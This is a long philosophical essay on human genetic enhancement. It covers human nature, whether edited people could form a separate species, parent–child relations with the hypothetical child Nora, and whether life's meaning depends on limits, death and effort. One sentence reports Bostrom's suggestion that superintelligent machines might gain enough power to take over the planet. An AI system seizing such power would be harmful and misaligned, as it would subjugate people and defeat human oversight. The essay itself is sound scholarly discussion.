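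Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, challenges the argument by asking whether enhanced people would lack dignity. He distinguishes two meanings of the word: a moral status that carries the right to a basic level of respect, and a quality of excellence or worthiness, which people have to very different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans could not have both. He also rejects the idea that recognising new beings must lower the standing of old ones. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else.

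This shows that posthumans could have dignity, but Fukuyama also worries that ordinary people would lose theirs. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that personhood has a threshold. Anyone who can respond to moral reasons and be accountable to others has the full status of a person, and having more of this ability does not bring a higher status. On this view, a brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a mediocre one. If Buchanan is right, enhanced people who claimed a higher moral status would be mistaken. But infants and people with advanced dementia may not reach the threshold, so they would need protection on some other ground.

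Enhanced people might make that mistake anyway. Buchanan takes seriously the possibility that they would build institutions too complicated for ordinary people to take part in, then deny everyone else particular rights, much as adults now deny children the vote. So part of Fukuyama's argument still holds as a political prediction. Equal rights may not logically require equal abilities, but large genetic differences could weaken public support for equal rights if that support depends on people seeming roughly alike. Losing the vote would be a capability loss for the people excluded, and a society that stopped believing in equality would also have changed its values for the worse.

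### Does human nature determine what is good for people?

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist who chaired George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, is more concerned about what enhancement would do to the enhanced. Bostrom quotes him at length. Kass writes that cockroaches and humans each have a nature of their own, that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be dehumanising too. (His separate arguments about ageing and happiness concern the value of limits.) His reasoning can be put like this:

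1. What is good for a creature depends on the kind of creature it is.
2. Human beings have a particular nature, and with it a particular good.
3. So people who remade their nature would lose the human good, even if they became stronger or cleverer.

Suppose that parents have a child edited to need no company, and he lives happily alone. By the standards of ordinary human nature, he is missing something important. But if what is good for a creature depends on its own nature, the child should be judged by his, and by that standard he may be doing very well. To say that the child has lost out, Kass needs to hold that friendship is good for some reason besides its being typical of humans, and with that reason he would no longer need to appeal to human nature.

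Human nature is also hard to treat as a standard because so much of it is bad. The New Republic's *Keeping Up With the Cloneses*, another review of Fukuyama's book, recalls John Stuart Mill's observation that digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes all break the rule that people should follow nature. Bostrom lists murder, rape, genocide, torture and racism among the products of human nature. In *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan argues that human nature contains good and bad characteristics, and that because people can already tell them apart, they must have some idea of the good that does not come from human nature alone. He concludes that they would still have that idea if human nature changed.

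According to Tobey, Fukuyama answers that some natural tendencies are more fundamental than others. Violence may be natural, but so is the tendency to control it, and people who think about their situation can see that they need rules against violence to secure other natural ends, such as property. Tobey objects that this rules out only arrangements that collapse. If communism failed because it did not suit human beings, we have a reason to avoid it, but we still don't know which of the many workable societies is good.

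Kass also predicts that complete technical control over human nature would inevitably produce drug-induced contentment and "souls without loves and longings", as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that the inhabitants of Huxley's world are not enhanced. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them intellectually and emotionally, and have conditioned them not to want independence. Huxley's world is therefore a poor example of what enhancement would do, and much of what is wrong with it is a loss of capability. Bostrom accepts that some changes to human nature would be debasing, but he denies that the ability to make changes inevitably leads to debasement. Kass's examples, which come largely from fiction and philosophy, are weak evidence that it does.

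Fukuyama's talk contains a stronger argument than either of these, which is that human nature has protected people from tyranny. Marx expected people to feel unlimited altruism towards the whole species, but they care mostly about their families and friends, and socialist states that tried to abolish private property and subordinate the family failed. Those states had only crude tools, such as labour camps. A future government with a scientific understanding of the brain might succeed in making people who fit its plans. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview from about 25 years after the book, Joseph Noel Walker restates the related worry that if liberal democracy works because it satisfies human nature, changing that nature could undermine it.

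This argument assumes only that people are stubborn in ways that rulers find hard to overcome, not that human nature is good. It supports keeping the power to alter people's dispositions away from governments, but has much less bearing on what parents should be free to do.

### Is human nature too finely balanced to change?

Buchanan's point that human nature includes bad traits suggests an obvious plan, which is to remove the bad ones and keep the rest. Fukuyama thinks that this would not work. In a passage quoted by Reason, a libertarian magazine, he says that people who were never violent could not defend themselves, and that "if we never felt jealousy, we would also never feel love". As an argument:

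1. People's good traits depend on their bad ones.
2. Nobody understands these connections well enough to remove the bad traits and keep the good.
3. So attempts to improve human nature will probably damage what is best in it.

In These Times' *All Too Human*, also a review of Fukuyama's book, gave an early answer. If the genome is so complex and fragile, genetic engineers will never get far with complicated traits like memory or competitiveness, and there will be no posthuman future to fear. This is a good reply to predictions of a successful posthuman race, but it is less reassuring for the children of a failed attempt. The review describes hypothetical people who cannot forget anything and others who literally never give up.

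Buchanan sees no reason to assume that good and bad traits are so closely connected that removing some of the bad would seriously endanger the good. Ordinary variation between people supports him. If love required jealousy, the least jealous people should be the least loving, but that is not most people's experience. Reason raises the case of a gene for suicidal depression that engineers learn to suppress. It is hard to name anything good that everyone else would lose if nobody had that condition.

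Some traits are connected, however, and Annas and colleagues add that genes usually interact in complex, unpredictable ways. They want anyone who proposes a risky activity to have to show that it is more likely to help than to harm. This is a reasonable safety rule, especially for edits that affect mood or character, because the damage might not be apparent until the child had grown up. But the caution should be proportionate to what is unknown. Knowledge can improve, and leaving a harmful trait alone also does harm. The argument from balance can therefore support delay, trials and small steps, but not a permanent ban on every change.

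### Could editing create a superhuman species?

Some critics fear that gene editing would split humanity in two. In one of his last essays, the physicist Stephen Hawking predicted that once "superhumans" appeared, unimproved humans would be unable to compete and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". Annas and colleagues expect violence if scientists succeed in making "better" children. They argue that a new species or subspecies will emerge and will probably view ordinary humans as inferior, fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans may then attack first. They propose a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, under which countries would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned or deliberately edited embryo. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 already shows some concern for the species as well as for individuals and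 society, a feature that *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* describes as notable in a binding human rights treaty.

In *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, Kornienko (2025) tests whether the new species could arise. Any two people differ at about one in every 1,000 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA), or about 3 million in total. A modern human and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many. Kornienko relaxes that standard and supposes that two differences in every 1,000 base pairs, or about 6 million spread across the whole genome, would be enough to make superhumans a separate species.

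Enhancement would come nowhere near splitting humans into separate species. Even a thousand edits would equal only about 0.03% of the 3 million genetic differences between two ordinary people. Kornienko adds that even 6 million differences might be too few to cause a split, because humans are genetically very uniform for a species and could probably vary much more while remaining one.

The number of differences is a rough yardstick, as she recognises. What matters more is reproductive isolation, in which something stops two groups from having children together. She considers several ways in which it might happen:

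- **Distance.** The groups could live apart. By natural evolution, this might take a million years, and at "a wild guess" a thousand years with editing.
- **Preference.** Superhumans could find everyone else unattractive. Something like this happened among finches on the Galápagos Islands. A few birds arrived from another island and bred with the locals, but their large-beaked offspring did not attract local mates and bred only with each other. The new group was isolated within two generations.
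- **Incompatible biology.** Engineers could alter the genes by which sperm and egg recognise each other, rearrange chromosomes or change the DNA in mitochondria, so that enhanced and ordinary people could not have healthy, fertile children together.

Kornienko doubts that human preferences would ever be strict enough to prevent all mixed marriages without a state to enforce the rule. Biological incompatibility would prevent mixing, but parents would have no reason to choose it, because it would not benefit the child and would make them effectively infertile with ordinary partners. Parents would also choose different traits. Some would pay for musical talent and others for strength, and some might prefer a child pushy enough for Wall Street while others wanted a kind one. With such varied edits, their children would not form a single group distinct from everyone else. She concludes that only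 a totalitarian government with control over reproduction could produce a superhuman species.

This is convincing as an argument about species, but the violence that Annas and colleagues fear does not require two species, since every genocide in recorded history has taken place within a single species. Kornienko acknowledges that racists have treated other groups as subspecies without any genetic basis, and that the public might come to see edited people the same way.

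Kornienko and Bostrom both argue that violence between modified and unmodified people is unlikely. Kornienko points out that academic mathematicians and professional basketball players have abilities far above average but have not formed supremacist movements. Bostrom observes that the tallest 90% of the population could already gang up and enslave the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent this. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, with no clear line dividing them into opposing sides.

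These comparisons somewhat understate the risk. Mathematicians and tall people do not usually inherit wealth and political office along with their abilities. An enhanced upper class might, which would make it more like a hereditary aristocracy, and aristocracies have held serfs and slaves. Bostrom also makes an exception for a being or small group with abilities great enough to take over the planet, and he suggests that superintelligent machines could eventually raise that concern. In any of these cases, ordinary people would risk death or subjugation. That would be a capability risk, and it would not show that the enhanced people's own lives were worse.

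### Could a few edits change people's character?

Kornienko also asks whether editing could "disrupt human nature" without creating a new species. She notes that the philosopher Tim Lewens would rather drop the concept of human nature from this debate, but she adopts a practical definition from the philosopher Norman Daniels, who treats it as the set of universal human features that matter most to people. Nobody would think pig nature had changed if a genetic change made pigs produce human proteins in their organs, but everyone would if pigs began to talk. On Daniels's account, human nature changes only if an important trait changes greatly in most of the population.

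Kornienko grants that editing could meet the first two of those conditions. Her example is congenital hypertrichosis, a rare condition in which thick hair covers the body and face. In some cases it involves very few genes, so editors could reproduce it fairly easily. It would hide the facial expressions people rely on to communicate. She also says that making people more aggressive, shy or unloving would probably count as a change in human nature. The enhancements people usually discuss, such as better memory or social skills, would be much harder to produce.

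Her main objection is that the change would not spread. For it to spread, most parents would have to use IVF instead of conceiving naturally, and then edit the same trait. She thinks they are very unlikely to do this unless a totalitarian government forces them to, and adds that such a government would ignore a ban on editing anyway. She also argues that human nature has changed before without disaster. World life expectancy rose from 34 years in 1913 to 71 in 2021, people have grown taller, and the internet has transformed how they learn and communicate.

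The historical comparison with public health and the internet doesn't show what would happen if people's underlying emotional dispositions changed, which is the case that worries Kass. Fukuyama pointed out in his talk that public health had mostly let more people reach their natural lifespan, without lengthening it. The internet changed people's surroundings and habits.

Kornienko also describes a route that does not require totalitarianism, in which IVF and editing become cheap and simple and social pressure persuades most parents to use them. She places this in the "very far future", which is fair given how few births now involve IVF. On her account, a widespread change would require either coercion or very strong social pressure, and the pressure could build up in a free society. Her point about bans is also limited, because a law that would not restrain a dictator might still restrain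 clinics and parents.

The requirement that most people be affected also determines only whether a change counts as a change in human nature, not whether it is bad. Suppose that one couple in twenty bought a genetic edit to make their children calmer, and that it also weakened the children's attachment to other people. No one yet knows how to make such an edit. Since most people would be unaffected, human nature would not have changed by Daniels's test. But if close attachments matter as much as most people think, those children would have worse lives.

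## Would choosing children's genes damage relations between generations?

Suppose two parents pay for a genetic edit that gives their daughter, Nora, exceptional musical talent. No one can make such an edit today, but this one works and has no side effects. Nora grows up healthy and fond of her parents, and she can do everything other children can. Several philosophers think the edit would still do harm, because Nora's parents chose part of what she is and she had no say.

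If they are right, this is a value risk, because a relationship has become worse even though nobody in the family has fallen ill or lost an ability. Anyone who thinks that relations between parents and children are part of a good life will conclude that the family's lives are worse too, even if the family never notices. The American political philosopher Michael Sandel worries mainly about what choosing does to parents and to society, while the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries about the child.

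### Sandel on children as gifts

In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) sets aside the familiar objections about safety, fairness and the destruction of embryos. He describes a clinic in Virginia that sorted sperm so couples could choose a child's sex before conception. It served only families who wanted to balance boys and girls, and most of its clients chose girls. If this still seems troubling, the reason must be something other than those objections.

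Sandel sees some merit in the objection that enhancement makes achievements less our own, since admiration for a home run hit on steroids shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". But he thinks the deeper problem is too much agency, a "drive to mastery" over nature, including human nature. He thinks people with this drive stop appreciating that life is a gift, meaning that our talents are not wholly our own doing and that not everything is open to whatever use we might want to make of it. He calls this appreciation partly religious, but says non-religious people can share it.

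The attitude matters most in parenthood. People choose friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they do not choose their children, and so parents learn what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". May distinguishes accepting love, which affirms a child as she is, from transforming love, which tries to make her life better. Parents who only accept end up neglecting the child, and parents who only transform end up badgering and rejecting her. Sandel does not object to curing disease, and he thinks parents have a duty to develop their children's talents. In his view, Nora's parents went wrong when they decided in advance which talents she would have, and that attitude would spoil the relationship even if they never made her practise.

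If many parents did the same, Sandel expects the effects to reach well beyond the family. People would become less humble, because parents would no longer have to learn to live with what they did not choose. People would also be held responsible for so much more that it would become a burden. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might in future blame him for being too short. The parents of a tone-deaf boy in Nora's class might have to explain why they left him that way.

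Solidarity would weaken too. Sandel thinks the best reason for successful people to share what they earn is that their talents are good luck. He compares this with health insurance, in which people pool their risks because none of them knows who will fall ill. If some of them learned from genetic tests that they would stay healthy, they would leave, and everyone else's premiums would rise sharply. Similarly, people who thought of their talents as achievements might feel they owed nothing to people who lacked them.

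### Is it wrong to want this kind of control?

The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel in *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005). Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, sets out her main criticism, that people can want mastery in different ways. Nora's parents probably want control over her genes because they love music and think it will enrich her life. So they value something outside their own will, which Sandel fears mastery would make impossible. Even people who want mastery for its own sake may want other things too, and can be glad of good things they did not plan.

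Kamm adds that a bad motive need not make an act wrong. She imagines a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness only because he wants to dominate nature. He may not be admirable, but he is surely allowed to continue.

In the 2007 book that grew out of his essay, Sandel answered that he was not accusing individual parents of a sinful motive. He was concerned that enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being" would erode unconditional love, humility and solidarity. This deals with the blindness case, but it also makes much of his argument a prediction about how people would behave, and he needs evidence for that prediction.

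The prediction about solidarity is the least convincing. Kurtulmuş points out that luck would still matter even with perfect genetic control, because two equally gifted people can fare very differently. Nora's parents also paid for her edit, so she has done no more to earn her talent than a natural musician has. She might still take credit for it without justification, as people who inherit fortunes sometimes do.

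Sandel's argument about responsibility is stronger. Once parents can choose their children's genes, leaving those genes to chance is also a choice, and other people can criticise them for it. Cutas (2025), in *Sci-Fi Parenthood and the End of Love*, rejects most objections like Sandel's but agrees that the growing power to test and alter embryos creates pressure to make the "responsible" choice.

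### Would the parents love her for her talent?

Another worry is that Nora's parents will love her only if she plays well. *Parental Genetic Shaping and Parental Environmental Shaping* (Gheaus, 2016) quotes Kamm, who compares having a child with looking for a partner. Someone may hope to meet a person who is kind or artistic, but once they love a particular person, they would not swap them for another with the same qualities. Kamm thinks that before a child exists, parents may also consider what qualities they would like the child to have.

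Cutas adds that there is no child to love while the embryo is still in a dish, since love develops within a relationship. People also have children for much worse reasons, such as to produce an heir or because everyone expects it, and nobody knows whether those motives alone damage the relationship. Adoptive parents may care about a child's age, sex or ethnicity, and many change the child's name, yet people praise them for adopting.

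These replies show that parents can choose a child's traits and still love her wholeheartedly, but Nora may still doubt her parents' love. In an earlier paper that Cutas discusses, Gheaus argued that selecting for looks, intelligence or temperament gives children a reason to think their parents' love is conditional, and that nothing the parents do later can undo this. But Gheaus also expected that if enhancement became common, parents who refused it might seem less loving. Cutas observes that children could then feel less loved whichever choice their parents had made.

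### Is an edit different from piano lessons?

Nora's parents could have tried to make her a musician by sending her to lessons from the age of four. The philosopher Nicholas Agar holds that if parents may produce a trait by changing a child's environment, they may also produce it by changing her genome. Sandel agrees that the two are similar in spirit, but he thinks the resemblance counts against the tutors, tennis camps and test-preparation courses of ambitious modern parents. People who accept the comparison must therefore judge the two practices alike, but they could either accept both or criticise both.

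Gheaus thinks that choosing a child's genes does differ from giving her piano lessons. Parents decide whether to have a child, and the child has no such choice, but until now they have been equal in that neither could choose whom they would get. Gheaus compares two communities that practise arranged marriage. In one, men decide whether to marry but have no say about whom. In the other, men may also pick from a few women whose characteristics they know. The women have no choice in either community. Gheaus finds the second arrangement worse in at least one way, because it makes the spouses less equal, and Nora's parents have gained a similar advantage over her. Piano lessons do not give them this advantage, because the family already exists when the lessons begin.

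Gheaus's argument is more modest than Sandel's. She exempts edits that prevent disease or disability, because parents need some unequal powers to protect their children. She also accepts that a large enough gain in a child's welfare could outweigh the inequality. Her view implies that the objection would disappear if someone who had no part in the choice raised Nora, even though Nora's genes would be the same. That is reasonable for an objection about relationships, but it means the loss need not affect Nora's own prospects. Parents already choose their children's country, first language and often religion. Choosing one talent seems a real but small addition to those powers.

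### Habermas on being the author of one's life

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Habermas argues that moral life depends on people being able to see themselves as authors of their own lives and to treat others the same way. *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, quotes his claim that someone who designs another person changes the conditions in which that person forms an identity "in an asymmetrical and irrevocable way". He objects to this even if the designers mean well and the edit succeeds.

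At sixteen, Nora can argue with her parents, give up the violin or decide that they were right, just as she could if lessons had made her a musician. But she cannot undo the edit. She may wonder whose ambition she is fulfilling if she plays, or feel that she is wasting what her parents paid for if she stops. Children usually become their parents' equals as they grow up, but Nora's parents will always be the people who designed her, and she can never have that role in their lives.

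Habermas makes an exception for edits that prevent severe disease. Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature*, another review, explains that he does so because parents can presume a child would consent to avoiding such a disease. A rational person might well refuse an enhancement, however, so imposing one treats the future person as an object.

The most common reply is that nobody chooses their genes. Sandel makes this reply himself, which is why he does not rest his own case on the child's freedom. Without the edit, Nora's talents would have come from the "genetic lottery", and she would have had no more say in them. This is a good answer to the claim that the edit took away a choice she would otherwise have had. It is a weaker answer to Habermas, who cares whether a trait comes from chance or from another person's will, because Nora's parents made the edit with plans for her.

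A better reply is that Habermas exaggerates what genes do. Cutas points out that a gifted child may not want to use her gift, and that no one can predict how genes will work in a particular environment. Parents also influence their children irreversibly when they choose each other and decide where to live. Nora's feeling of being someone else's project might depend less on the edit than on what people around her believe about genes. If they thought of genes as destiny, she could feel designed even if the edit had done very little.

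McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, traces similar worries to the writer C. S. Lewis and the theologian Paul Ramsey, and concludes that they resonate with many people but fail. Habermas's argument does fail as a case against every enhancement, since Nora can still direct her own life.

### Should parents choose the best life they can?

The philosopher Julian Savulescu (2001) argues the opposite. His principle of "procreative beneficence" holds that, of the children they could have, parents should select one who is expected, on the available information, to have the best life, or at least as good a life as the others. By this principle, if a gift for music makes a life better, Nora's parents did what good parents should do.

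Savulescu wrote about selecting embryos, which differs from editing them because it determines which child is born. If Nora's parents had selected her embryo for its musical promise, a different choice would have produced another child instead. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *A not so new eugenics*, cites Derek Parfit's observation that no particular person is better or worse off for such a decision. Nora could hardly complain that the choice had harmed her, provided her life was worth living. Sandel and Gheaus could still object, because they are concerned with the parents' attitude and the relationship they create.

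Procreative beneficence is only as good as parents' judgement of what makes a life go well. Gheaus mentions a worry that the philosopher Jonathan Wolff raises but does not endorse. Wolff recalls a television story about robot children who were polite, hard-working, good at sports and deeply dull. Most people can agree that a child is better off without a painful disease, but it is much harder to say whether she is better off as a musician. The principle would also add to the burden of responsibility that Sandel describes, since parents who left their child's traits to chance would have neglected a duty.

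### What if the edit changed what she wanted?

Now suppose that Nora's edit gave her a strong desire to make music, rather than an ability, and that she would experience this desire as her own. Many liberal defenders of enhancement would object. According to Sandel, Agar would let parents improve only those capacities that do not bias a child's choice of life plan. Kurtulmuş explains that Allen Buchanan and his co-authors likewise think parents must respect a child's right to an "open future", which includes helping her gain skills useful for many different plans. Health easily passes these tests, but a desire to make music does not. Musical talent is a borderline case, because it leaves other careers open but makes one of them more tempting.

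The replies to Sandel and Habermas are not equally useful for defending both kinds of edit.

| Reply | An all-purpose trait, such as health | A goal, such as wanting to make music |
|---|---|---|
| Parents may want control for the child's sake (Kamm) | Works | Works only if the goal is good for her |
| Parents can love a child whose traits they chose (Kamm, Cutas) | Works | Works |
| Parents may shape a trait by upbringing (Agar) | Works | Works only if they may also raise her to have that goal |
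| Nobody chooses their genes | Shows that she is no less free than others | Does not justify steering her towards someone else's plan |
| Parents should seek the best life for the child (Savulescu) | Works, since health helps with most plans | Needs a standard other than her own satisfaction |
| Genes do not determine a life (Cutas) | Works | Gets weaker as editing becomes more reliable |

Nora's satisfaction with her music would be weak evidence that such an edit was good for her, because the edit helped create the desire by which she judges her life. Sandel (2002), in *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, imagines that engineers have altered hens so that they no longer want to roam. The hens are content in small cages and suffer less than ordinary hens. Sandel thinks that unease about this case must come from a sense that life is a gift. A simpler explanation is that the engineers changed the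 hens' desires to suit the farmer. The same complaint would apply to Nora's parents if they had mainly wanted a musician in the family.

A religious upbringing also gives children goals they did not choose, and many abandon those goals as adults. They can do so because they have other desires and ideas with which to question their faith. Nora could question an added love of music in the same way. An edit that made her unable to lose interest in music, or unable to take other goals seriously, would be much worse, and Habermas's argument is most persuasive against edits like these.

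### Would each year's children soon be out of date?

Sparrow argues in *Yesterday's Child* (2019) that choosing genes could also change how edited children compare with those born after them. Anyone who expects gene editing to become good enough for enhancement must assume that it will improve quickly, and when a technology improves quickly, its older products become obsolete. If the available edits get better every year, Nora's will soon be out of date, and every other edited child's eventually will be too. Nora might see herself as an old model, and her younger brother might have a better version of the talent that was supposed to make her special.

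How much this matters depends on whether an enhancement is valuable in itself or only in comparison with what others have. Protection against a disease is worth as much to Nora after later children receive something better. So is her pleasure in playing. Her chance of a place in an orchestra is different, because she has to compete for it, and it could fall every year. (Unedited musicians would be further behind still, so the argument does not give any one couple a reason to refuse the edit while others accept it.)

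Older workers already face younger rivals with newer training, but they can often retrain, whereas no one can edit Nora again as an embryo. However, yearly progress may be unrealistic, because scientists would need to wait a decade or more to see how well an edit for musical talent had worked. They could find promising genetic variants sooner by studying adults, but they would not know how the edited children would turn out.

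### How do parents and children feel about existing technologies?

No one has grown up with a genetic edit for talent, so evidence must come from other practices. Some parents clearly want to influence traits that have nothing to do with disease. Sandel reports that by 1996, 40% of prescriptions for human growth hormone were for unapproved uses, as doctors prescribed it to children whose shortness had no medical cause. A large Californian sperm bank told him that its ideal donor was six feet tall with a college degree, because customers wanted such donors.

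Donor conception is a useful comparison because parents often choose a donor partly for such traits. *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* (Golombok et al., 2023) followed 65 British families who had used donated eggs, donated sperm or a surrogate, and 52 who had conceived without help. When the children were 20, the two groups did not differ in psychological well-being or the quality of family relationships. Young people who had learned about their origins before age seven had less negative relationships with their mothers than those who found out later.

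This is good evidence that an unusual, carefully planned conception need not harm family life, and it suggests that Nora's parents should tell her about the edit early. However, the sample is small enough that the study could have missed modest differences. More importantly, the parents in the study needed help to have a child at all, and most had not paid for a particular talent that the child might fail to show. Cutas cites research suggesting that children may come to care about quite different things from those their parents feared, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions on either side.

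Researchers will be able to run a closer test when children whose parents chose them using a genetic score for intelligence are old enough to interview. The most informative interviews will be with those who turned out less intelligent than their parents had hoped.

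## Would life lose its meaning if technology removed its limits?

Nora, the girl whose parents bought her a genetic edit for musical talent, still has to practise, find people who want to hear her, and one day grow old. Some critics of enhancement think limits like these help give life meaning. They fear that if technology removed these limits, people would be safe and capable but empty. Whether that is likely depends on what makes a life meaningful, because a person can be happy without living a meaningful life.

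### Happiness and meaning

Happiness, in the everyday sense, is how a life feels from the inside. A good life usually includes it, along with things such as health, friendship and treating people decently. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) adds meaning to the list and argues that it reduces neither to happiness nor to morality. One of her examples is staying up all night to sew a butterfly costume for her daughter. She would rather sleep, so she isn't serving her own interests, and no duty requires her to get the wings right. She does it out of love. People can love philosophy, music or a garden in much the same way, and Wolf thinks lives get their meaning from attachments like these.

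Wolf's short definition is that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to care about something worth caring about, and do something with it instead of merely admiring it. In another version, quoted in a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), Wolf adds that the person's efforts must be at least somewhat successful.

The requirement of worth is the controversial part. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that they took pity on him and gave him a drug that made him love pushing stones more than anything else. Taylor thought this would make Sisyphus's life good. Wolf sympathizes more with people who disagree, since Sisyphus still achieves nothing. She suspects that the drug might even make him worse off in one way, because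 either he sees something in the stone that isn't there or his mind has become too dull to imagine anything better to do.

Anyone who thinks things have worth only because of people's feelings about them will agree with Taylor. On that view, life can lose its meaning only if people become bored or alienated, and a good enough drug would cure both.

Leon Kass, the bioethicist who fears that enhancement would dehumanise people, is closer to Wolf. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) says that no music lover would settle for a pill that gave the pleasure of Mozart without the music. He also thinks that some bad feelings are fitting. Someone who witnesses a murder should remember it as horrible, and someone who cannot grieve has not loved. Kass accepts that such feelings can be crippling when extreme, so his argument is weak against treating trauma or depression but stronger against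 a permanent contentment that no longer responds to what happens.

### Does meaning depend on death?

Kass's boldest claim is that ageless bodies could leave everyone worse off, even if having one looked good for each person. He admits that refusing an ageless body seems perverse, so he asks what would happen if everybody accepted one. If all adults stayed as vigorous as 30-year-olds and then died suddenly, sons would never become stronger than their fathers. Old people would have little reason to retire, and the young would take longer to grow up because nobody would be making room for them.

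He also thinks that finitude matters within each person's life. People who always had more time would have less reason to take each day seriously. In his view, engagement, the taste for beauty and the ties between parents and children all depend on knowing that life will end. He adds that slow decline helps people to accept dying, as the essayist Montaigne noticed when he was ill. Someone who felt 30 until the last day would find death much harder to face.

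The social predictions are plausible, though rules about retirement and terms of office could deal with some of them. Montaigne's observation helps Kass less than it seems to, since the reason death would be harder to accept is that life would still be so good. The claim about seriousness is also hard to reconcile with history. Kass says his arguments have weight even against modest extensions of life, and average life expectancy has roughly doubled in the past century. Most of that rise came from fewer early deaths, but it let people count on having a future far more than their ancestors could. Kass suggests that it has already delayed maturity, which may be true, but it would be strange to claim that people now care half as much about their children or their work. Much of the urgency in life comes from deadlines unrelated to death, such as the single year in which a daughter is six.

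The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a tighter argument in 1973 and named it after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, takes an elixir that keeps her at age 37 for 300 years. By then everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought the same would eventually happen to anyone.

His argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Conditional desires assume that a person will go on living. She wants water and painkillers if she is going to be alive, but they are not what she lives for. Categorical desires give her a reason to go on, such as wanting to finish a novel or see her children grow up. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument in detail. In a shorter form, it is a dilemma:

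1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she now has.
2. If her character stays the same, she will then be intolerably bored.
3. If she develops completely different desires, the future person will not be her, or at least will not be someone whose life she now has reason to want.
4. So she has no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer is the best-known critic of the claim about boredom. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Climbing Everest once may be enough, but people can keep enjoying good food, sex, music and prayer if they space them out. Many categorical desires are also for things other than oneself, and these need never run out. A doctor who wants to cure diseases will keep finding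 new ones, and a reader will keep finding new novels. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect their opponents of picturing life as a library with a fixed number of books.

Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, replies that novelty of this kind is not enough. After a billion great paintings, the next one would be different but would no longer engage anyone in a new way. Pereira and Timmerman point out that he seems to need a threshold beyond which satisfying a desire adds nothing to a life, and it is hard to see what would set that threshold. The idea is especially odd for friendship, since few people would say they had already got everything they could out of having friends.

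Forgetting might also prevent boredom. Christopher Belshaw observes that he would tire of *Hamlet* on a twentieth viewing only if he remembered the other nineteen. Roy Perrett finds this prospect nauseating, since a person who kept forgetting her progress would be pursuing goals she had already reached many times. A forgetful immortal could meet Taylor's standard for a good life, but by Wolf's standard she would begin to resemble Sisyphus.

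The other half of the dilemma, about changing into someone else, has some intuitive support. Jeff McMahan imagines a 20-year-old with an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about 60 happy years but change her personality so much that she would hate the sports she now likes, love the music she now despises and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse the treatment.

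Experiments on attitudes to enhancement have found a similar protectiveness. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people in four studies about drugs to improve various traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits seen as fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to learn foreign languages. The difference disappeared when an advertising line presented a drug as enabling the person's real self instead of enhancing it. The studies are decent evidence that people want to remain themselves, but because the drugs were hypothetical and a slogan changed the answers, they are only weak evidence about which changes would prevent that.

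The change in a very long life would be gradual, which makes it less alarming than McMahan's treatment. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to overlapping threads in a rope, none of which has to run the whole length. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly, and nobody wants to become a fanatic, even gradually. David Benatar raises the most damaging objection to Williams, which is that children have almost none of the desires they will have as adults. A boy who dreams of being a footballer would find it very odd to learn that he was going to be a philosopher. By Williams's reasoning, the boy would have no reason to grow up, which is absurd.

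The argument survives only as a warning against choosing to live forever. Gorman concludes that a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. This would be a strong reason to refuse a life that one could never end, but medicine that lengthened life would not make it impossible to end. Elina Makropulos could stop taking the elixir, so her boredom after 300 years was a reason to stop then rather than to have refused the first dose.

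### Does meaning depend on effort?

Enhancement could also make things too easy. Kass asks whether he would know any physics if computer chips in his brain "downloaded" a textbook. He says that in ordinary learning, people can see how their own actions improve them, as when someone becomes braver by facing what frightens her. A drug or an implant acts on people without their participation, so the result becomes "detachable from the agent".

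For Kass, a drug that steadied a surgeon's hand or stopped a pianist's palms from sweating would not be cheating, because it would not be the source of the skill. By this test, Nora's edit does little harm, because she still has to learn every piece. A brain implant that replaced the learning would be a better example of what worries Kass. Even then, if the implant gave its owner real understanding, she could do new physics, and that work would be hers.

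The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries less about the source of people's abilities than about how far those abilities are extended. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts some moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range. He opposes radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond it.

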